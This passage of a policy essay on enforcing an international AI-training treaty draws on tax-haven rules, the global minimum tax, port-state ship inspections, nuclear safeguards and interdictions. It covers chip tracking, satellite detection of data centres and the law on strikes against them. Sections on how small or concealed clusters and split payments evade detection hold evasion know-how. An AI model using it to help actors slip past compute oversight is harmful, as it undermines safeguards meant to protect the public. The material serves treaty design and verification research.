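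The results agree with Elsayyad and Konrad's model, in which closing havens in sequence enriches those that remain, and Johannesen and Zucman recommend one agreement covering all of them. If an AI agreement copied the twelve-treaty rule and let hosts leave a list by collecting signatures, they would collect the ones that required them to give up the least. A better test would be whether inspectors had visited a country's large clusters and seen their customer records.

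The treaties were also weak because a government could get information only by asking about a particular person. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if host countries answered questions only about developers whom other states already suspected. Since 2017 about a hundred governments have exchanged account information automatically, and in 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. The equivalent for AI would be automatic reports on every customer that rents a large computing cluster.

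### A tax that works without the haven

More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earn them. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* gives the threshold for these companies as €750 million of revenue. If a country charges less than 15 per cent, another country may collect the difference as a top-up tax.

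Suppose a German company's subsidiary in a haven earns €100 million and pays 3 per cent tax there. The rules exempt part of the profit if the subsidiary has real staff and equipment. Once a transition ends in 2033, the exempt part will be 5 per cent of the wages it pays and of the value of its buildings and machines. If these come to €200 million, €10 million of profit is exempt, and the top-up is

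(15% − 3%) × (€100 million − €10 million) = €10.8 million.

The haven has the first right to collect this money, and Germany can collect it if the haven doesn't. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can divide the sum among themselves, as GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains. The company pays the same amount whoever collects it, so the haven's low rate attracts it much less, and the haven loses €10.8 million of revenue if it leaves the collection to others. A haven therefore does better by taxing, whatever the other havens do, whereas after the 2009 crackdown each treaty one haven signed made secrecy more profitable for the others.

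More than 60 countries had adopted the minimum tax by August 2026, according to GGI. Governments can still use taxes to compete for data centres, because the minimum tax exempts some income based on the value of a site's equipment and buildings. A site with €3 billion of chips and buildings could earn €150 million a year free of the top-up tax.

### The exemption for American companies

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, arguing that it gave other countries power over American income. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. Republicans dropped the plan in June 2025, when the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies, as The Independent's *US-based multinational companies will be exempt from global tax deal* reports. OECD's *International community agrees way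 forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) announced the full arrangement on 5 January, which 147 countries and territories supported.

Under the exemption described in Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement On Pillar Two "Side-By-Side" Package* (2026), a company can choose, for financial years from 2026, to owe no top-up tax to its parent's country or to third countries if its home country taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The United States was the first country to qualify. A host country's own top-up tax still applies.

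If the company in the example were American, the haven could still collect the €10.8 million, but no other country could collect it under the global rules. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it pools profits from all countries, so high taxes paid in one can offset low taxes in another. A haven that depends mainly on American companies may therefore gain again by taxing them at a low rate.

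Countries are still writing the exemption into national law. The European Commission confirmed in January 2026 that it could apply under the existing EU directive (KPMG's *EC publishes notice in support of Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*). In November, Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) expected Ireland to enact it before the end of the year while continuing to charge American companies its domestic top-up tax. Britain had published draft legislation, according to Slaughter and May's *Tax And The City* (2026). The OECD has promised a review by 2029, which could lead to changes (Skadden, 2026).

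US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a victory for American sovereignty. Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax transparency, told The Independent that it would let the largest American companies keep parking profits in havens. She later told the International Bar Association that the deal both weakens and preserves the minimum tax. A complete American refusal, followed by retaliation, might have ended the tax.

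### Charging developers wherever they train

An AI treaty could use a similar top-up to enforce ordinary safety rules. In the earlier example, a rule requiring $20 million of paperwork a year cost a developer about $170 million over twelve years. If treaty members charged a developer that had avoided the rule $170 million before admitting any of its models, the developer would save nothing by moving abroad. A host country could then adopt the same rule without losing business, much as a low-tax country can now collect the top-up itself.

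Liability works similarly. Members' courts could make a developer pay for harm its model causes in their countries, wherever it trained the model. This should deter a large company with offices and customers in those countries, at least from causing harms it could afford to pay for.

Liability does much less to deter a catastrophe. Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets plans a training run that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $20 million, and the run is worth doing for the company if it expects to earn more than that. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller harms, but $1 trillion is more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

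A tax office that misses a payment this year can collect it next year with interest. But no later penalty can undo a training run that has killed people or produced a dangerous model that criminals have already copied, so fines and import bans help only if they deter the run.

### Inspecting foreign ships in port

In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not make Liberia supervise its ships better, but they controlled the ports those ships needed. In January 1982 fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships to common standards and share the results. It now has 28 members, although the other members suspended Russia in 2022.

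Inspectors check a ship's papers, equipment and crew conditions against international conventions. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs it, and the owner loses income every day it is held. Member countries can ban a ship from their ports after repeated detentions. Under the main conventions, members must not treat ships from non-members more favourably, so an owner can't avoid the rules by registering in a country that has not joined.

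Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of them, detained 688 ships and banned 19. The organisation also grades countries as white, grey or black by their ships' record over three years. The table shows some results for 2023 to 2025, with rates calculated from the published totals.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate, per cent | List |
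|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0 | White |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | White |
| Morocco | 43 | 1 | 2.3 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | Black |

The grades compare each country's detention rate with a benchmark of 7 per cent and allow for chance. At that rate Panama would have had about 401 detentions. More than 433 would have put it on the black list, but it had fewer than 369 and so was graded white. Morocco's rate was much lower than Panama's, but one detention in 43 inspections is too little evidence for a white grade.

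The three largest open registries, where shipowners once went to escape strict rules, are now all on the white list. Shipowners had a reason to improve because higher-risk ships face more frequent inspections. Insurers and oil companies also demanded safer ships, so inspections may not explain all of the improvement. The Asia-Pacific equivalent of the Paris agreement carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* attributes a fall in accidents to these inspections, but this is the organisation's own assessment and relies on a correlation.

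Substandard ships are still in service. The detention rate in the Paris region rose from 3.81 per cent in 2023 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, well above its level before the pandemic. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives 9.07 per cent for the Black Sea region, although the two organisations may count detentions differently. Paris MoU also warns of ships with false flags and forged certificates, and of substandard ships that its inspectors can't reach because they sail through members' coastal waters without calling at a port.

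### Checks by cloud and payment companies

AI models can't be inspected at ports as ships can, but most developers need customers, payments and computers in other countries. Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies check their clients, as banks already must. He also expects investigators to depend on whistleblowers and journalists, as they do in financial cases. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs.

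Members could require a cloud company to see a training record before running any powerful model from outside. The record would show which chips the developer used, where and for how long, and models from non-members would need the same record as any others. Inspecting a model would be harder than checking a ship for rust, because nobody can reliably calculate from a finished model how much computing went into training it. The developer would therefore have to prove where the model came from, and inspectors would need a way to detect forged records.

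Cloud companies could not check a training run in a local operator's data centre, but a bank might be able to, because the customer has to pay for the run. The $360 million rental in the earlier example is large enough for a bank to question when the money goes to a listed country. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 325 chips would cost only about $7 million at the same hourly price, and a developer could divide that among several ordinary-looking invoices. These checks also would not stop a government from training a model in its own data centre for its own use. It would need nothing from member countries during the run, so they would have no chance to check it, as with a ship that never calls at their ports.

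### Small states on the list, large states off it

The governments that write blacklists have usually left themselves out. None of the fifteen places on FATF's first list belonged to FATF. The OECD named 35 tax havens the same year, but not Switzerland or Luxembourg, which were members. When the OECD published a new list during the G20 crackdown of 2009, China objected to including Hong Kong and Macao, and the OECD left them off. Hong Kong then gained more deposits than any other haven in Johannesen and Zucman's figures, an increase equal to about 2.5 per cent of all haven deposits in 2007. Chinese economic growth may explain part of the increase, but depositors also had reason to prefer a haven that a powerful government protected.

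The United States has had similar protection. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave it their lowest grade because it let people hide behind anonymous companies, but FATF never put it on a list. Congress passed a law requiring most companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States. Sharman and two colleagues asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies, and found that firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper identification than firms in rich countries. Nussbaum adds that American states such as Delaware, South Dakota and Wyoming compete for financial business much as offshore centres do.

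The United States has also stayed out of the automatic exchange of account information. In 2020 Elisa Casi and colleagues estimated that the exchange had reduced foreign deposits in offshore centres by 11.5 per cent, and found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States. As the largest hold-out, the United States became a more attractive place to hide money once small havens had accepted the rules.

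FATF has become somewhat less one-sided. It has grey-listed Turkey and South Africa, both G20 members. In 2024 it changed its procedure to concentrate on countries with large financial sectors and give the poorest more time. But none of the 22 countries on the June 2026 list belonged to the G20. FATF decides by consensus, so a member with enough allies can avoid a listing. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, without success.

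If only a few small countries could host a prohibited training run, an unfair blacklist that put pressure on them would still reduce the danger, even if the countries behind it were hypocrites. But a list that spared the United States would miss the most capable host. An exemption for American developers, like the one in the minimum tax, would also let them work in any haven that accepted them. Small states would have good reason to see such a list as protection for American companies.

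Port inspections under the Paris MoU offer a fairer model, because a formula sets each country's grade and no member votes on it. The tiny Cayman Islands rank first, the United States has to pass the same test, and Russia is on the grey list. An AI treaty could grade hosts by what inspectors found at their large clusters, starting with the countries that have the most clusters. But the formula would need to change for small hosts. The Paris MoU does not grade a country until it has at least 30 inspections, and a country with a single large cluster could complete a prohibited run long before inspectors had made that many visits.

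## Detecting a haven and stopping it

To stop a prohibited run in time, other governments have to notice the preparations for it. Suppose a chip distributor's records show that 2,000 H100s, worth about $60 million, have gone to a newly registered company in a country with no known data centre. The chips would draw about two megawatts. At the speed MIRI assumes in its draft, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

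### What outsiders can see

Sales records are a good place to start looking for a haven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry, a custody record for each chip and identity checks on buyers. Such a registry would flag the purchase in the example at once.

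It would help less with chips sold before it opened. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million with no known owner. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest also using documents from other suppliers, which may help because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips.

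Satellite images can then help find the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy. Cooling equipment is the main clue. In an image of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI recognised a row of rectangular units, each with 24 fans, as chillers. Epoch AI also uses building permits to find out what the images don't show, and heat images from drones to tell when a site starts running.

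Some satellites can measure heat as well. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. A hot roof means that machines are running, but they could be mining bitcoin or training AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because some rental deals are secret.

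People who worked on a prohibited project could report it. Under MIRI's draft, parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting violations. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system lacks such protections. But a site with 2,000 chips needs only a small crew, so few people could report it.

### How detection weakens as sites shrink

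The times and deadlines in this table come from Scher and colleagues. The descriptions of cooling equipment at the three larger sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s | Power | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Cooling equipment outside | MIRI's deadline for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 | Cooling towers or large chillers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 | Chillers like those on a hotel | Day 10 |
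| 100 | 100 kW | 117 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | 731 | Little or none | Two years |

Each deadline falls at or just before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a run at the limit. Meeting the first deadline looks realistic. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

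Electricity records have a similar limit. Steady power use day and night can distinguish a cluster from an office, but not from a cold store or a telephone exchange. Outsiders also can't get the records unless the power company cooperates.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A government could put the chips in an aluminium smelter, which already has a huge power supply, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters for that reason. It could also put them in data centres under the sea, but Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, says it is unclear whether training frontier models there is feasible.

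Searching for small sites also produces false alarms. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 buildings that could each hold a thousand chips, and one of them contains a prohibited project. If their method flags 90 per cent of real cases and 1 per cent of innocent buildings, it will flag about 100 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged building is the right one is then

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

If a second, equally accurate method also flags the building, and the two methods make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 45 per cent, and someone still has to go inside to check. Sales records and heat images might be independent enough, but images of the same chillers from two satellites would not be.

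### What inspectors can check inside

Inspectors can tell immediately whether a building is a data centre. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without any new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a data centre with its design documents, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to help rule out hidden rooms.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could log all its computing, and inspectors could repeat a sample on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the corrections that a large training run needs. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to keep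 checking the cables.

Most other methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor, which would sit beside an existing chip and monitor it. Until then, inspectors who can't tell what a cluster is doing can use a crude method that works today, which is to have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

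### When the host has no inspectors

The government in the example may know nothing about the 2,000 chips. Its customs officers may have recorded them as office computers, and it may not employ anyone who could recognise a training run.

Most countries have no reactor and very little nuclear material. Since the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed duties in their inspection agreements. About a hundred states have one. Under the original version, a state didn't have to tell the IAEA about a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there, and inspectors had little chance to check whether the state had as little material as it claimed.

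In 2005 the IAEA's board called the small quantities protocol a weakness in nuclear safeguards and changed its standard text. States that accept the new version must list their nuclear material, report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, and admit inspectors. The board could not impose these terms on states that already had the old version. Saudi Arabia kept its old protocol until the end of 2024, while it was building a research reactor.

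An AI treaty could likewise require little of a state without large clusters, as long as the state reports new sites early and inspectors can visit from the first day. But chips could be running in an existing building within weeks of delivery, while a reactor takes years to build. The inspectorate would therefore need reports from exporters as well as from the host.

Wealthier countries pay most of the IAEA's budget, and poorer members get a discount on the cost of inspections. In MIRI's draft, only members of the Executive Council pay, which at first means the United States and China. Poor host countries don't have to contribute, but either government could cripple the inspectorate by withholding its share.

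Charging data-centre operators for inspections would be safer. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on inspections and related work. Scher and colleagues count about 700 declared nuclear facilities, so this comes to about €230,000 per facility. Permanent inspectors at a large data centre would cost more, but even $5 million a year is less than the 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model earns in a day.

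Foreign experts would still need someone with legal authority to let them into a building. Several Pacific island states have solved a similar problem by sending their own officers aboard US Coast Guard ships to enforce local fishing laws in waters the states could not patrol alone. A regional AI inspectorate could supply the technicians, while a local official used the host country's legal powers to enter the building, seize the chips or cut off the electricity.

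### From a question to an attack in MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft, a party that suspects another can ask for an explanation. The other party must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The requesting party can also ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which goes ahead only if all council members agree. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

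Even if the council decided instantly, a question, an answer and an inspection could take six days, long enough for the 2,000 chips to finish their run. Larger clusters would finish sooner. The procedure therefore has to begin when someone buys the chips or installs the chillers.

| Step | Who decides | Protection against mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any party | The suspected party can reply |
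| Challenge inspection | All members of the council | Both sides approve the inspectors |
| Finding of a violation, with a call for sanctions or surrender of chips | All members of the council | Replies and any inspection results |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Any party, by itself | Public statement, then a review by the council |

Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under MIRI's draft. A challenge inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it, while the draft would let the United States or China veto one, even on its own soil. Still, no party to the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because a public accusation would do diplomatic damage. A country outside the AI agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors.

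MIRI calls the measures in the last row protective actions. Except in an emergency, a party must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change the government.

The most dangerous step is therefore subject to the weakest check beforehand. The review afterwards is not much stronger, because the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

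The draft's definitions make errors more likely because they count unauthorised AI development that exceeds its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Many existing models are already over the training limit, so a company that slightly exceeds it may only be repeating old work. Negotiators could require two independent kinds of evidence and a refused inspection before any attack, and have countries with no stake in the dispute judge the evidence. They could also promise to compensate a host that turned out to be innocent.

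### Stopping shipments

If the 2,000 chips were still at sea, other governments might be able to intercept them. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let it continue because no law prohibited the sale. The following year, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to cooperate in stopping shipments related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. More than a hundred governments have joined, but the initiative has no headquarters and gives them no new legal powers.

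The best-known seizure came in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities had the ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port. It was carrying uranium centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory, which a dealer had shipped through Dubai for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later, but it had been negotiating since March, so the seizure may have confirmed a decision that was already close.

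To make it easier to board ships, the United States signed agreements with eleven states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have large open ship registries. If Liberia does not respond within two hours of acknowledging an American request to board a ship, the United States may board it. These agreements are a good model for AI because small states kept authority over their ships but agreed in advance on how to use it.

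Permission to board a ship does not always lead to an inspection. In 2011 the US Navy approached the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize that it suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to an inspection, but the captain refused. The Americans did not use force, and the ship eventually turned back. Chips would be harder to intercept, since they usually travel by air and look like other computer equipment. Interception also cannot stop a developer that rents chips already in the host country.

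### Sanctions and strikes against nuclear programmes

Scher and colleagues cite sanctions and attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents for protective actions. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can take a measure, not that it will work.

Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea in 1992. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in 1993, and North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the Security Council banned trade in weapons and nuclear equipment, and later in coal, textiles and most other exports. North Korea's official exports fell by about 90 per cent between 2016 and 2018, but by then it had carried out five more nuclear tests, and it kept its weapons. It has also raised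 money through cybercrime. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, about 25 times the price of the 2,000 chips in the example.

Sanctions achieved more in Iran, where they helped produce the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service, and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

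Sabotage and bombing produced less certain delays. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, causing a delay that the Pentagon estimated at one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. About eight months after the bombing, the United States was at war with Iran again.

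Bombs damaged the large, fixed equipment, but inspectors lost track of the uranium, which was portable and the most valuable product. This problem could be worse with AI, because a trained model is much easier to move than uranium and its owner can copy it.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Under Article 42, the Security Council may authorise military action when it considers peaceful measures inadequate. Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

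MIRI's draft invokes Article 51, the UN Charter's self-defence provision, to justify attacks on AI projects, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack begins. The traditional test comes from an American protest over a British raid in 1837 and requires the need for self-defence to leave "no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a UN panel concluded that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future bomb, the council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then pursued a larger, secret programme.

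The argument for stretching Article 51 of the UN Charter is that an attack by a superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to respond, so the last chance for self-defence would come before it. Some American and British lawyers already argue that a threat can be imminent if waiting would forfeit the last chance to stop it. If a particular training run were almost certain to kill everyone, few people would want the law to forbid other countries from stopping it.

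However, nobody can show in advance that a particular training run would be fatal. Experts disagree about the danger, and no test predicts which run it would be. Governments can also be wrong about simpler facts. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over chemical and biological weapons that it no longer had. A looser rule would also apply to every country. If suspicion of dangerous training justified an attack, China could cite that rule to attack Colossus, and the United States could cite it to attack any large Chinese cluster. These objections seem stronger than the argument for change, at least while the evidence is this uncertain.

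The parties to MIRI's draft would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. That promise would not bind a country outside the agreement, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those in other treaties. Sabotage by computer can also count as a use of force under the Charter. Legal experts convened by a NATO research centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment.

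The Security Council could lawfully authorise an attack if no permanent member vetoed it. It has never done so solely to stop a weapons programme. Its sanctions on Iran and North Korea relied on Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf, causing structural damage and power loss, and water from the sites' fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Brookings notes that an attacker can shut down a large cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can build underground or install air defences, but both measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

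Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Even during a war, a civilian building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A building where a company trains a model for commercial use would rarely meet that test. In peacetime, attacking it would violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, whatever the building contained.

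An attack could also easily fail. It prevents a prohibited model only if the attacker has found the right building, training is unfinished and nobody has a saved copy elsewhere. If each condition independently has an even chance of holding, the attack works one time in eight. Someone who believes the model would otherwise kill everyone might accept those odds. But the attack could also kill staff, cut off hospitals and banks that use the same site, and start a war. Other developers would learn to hide their chips in smaller buildings, where satellites are least useful.

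If the host consents, its own officials can disconnect the electrical transformer. This stops the run as surely as a drone strike would, but leaves the machines intact, so inspectors can search them for evidence of where any copies went.
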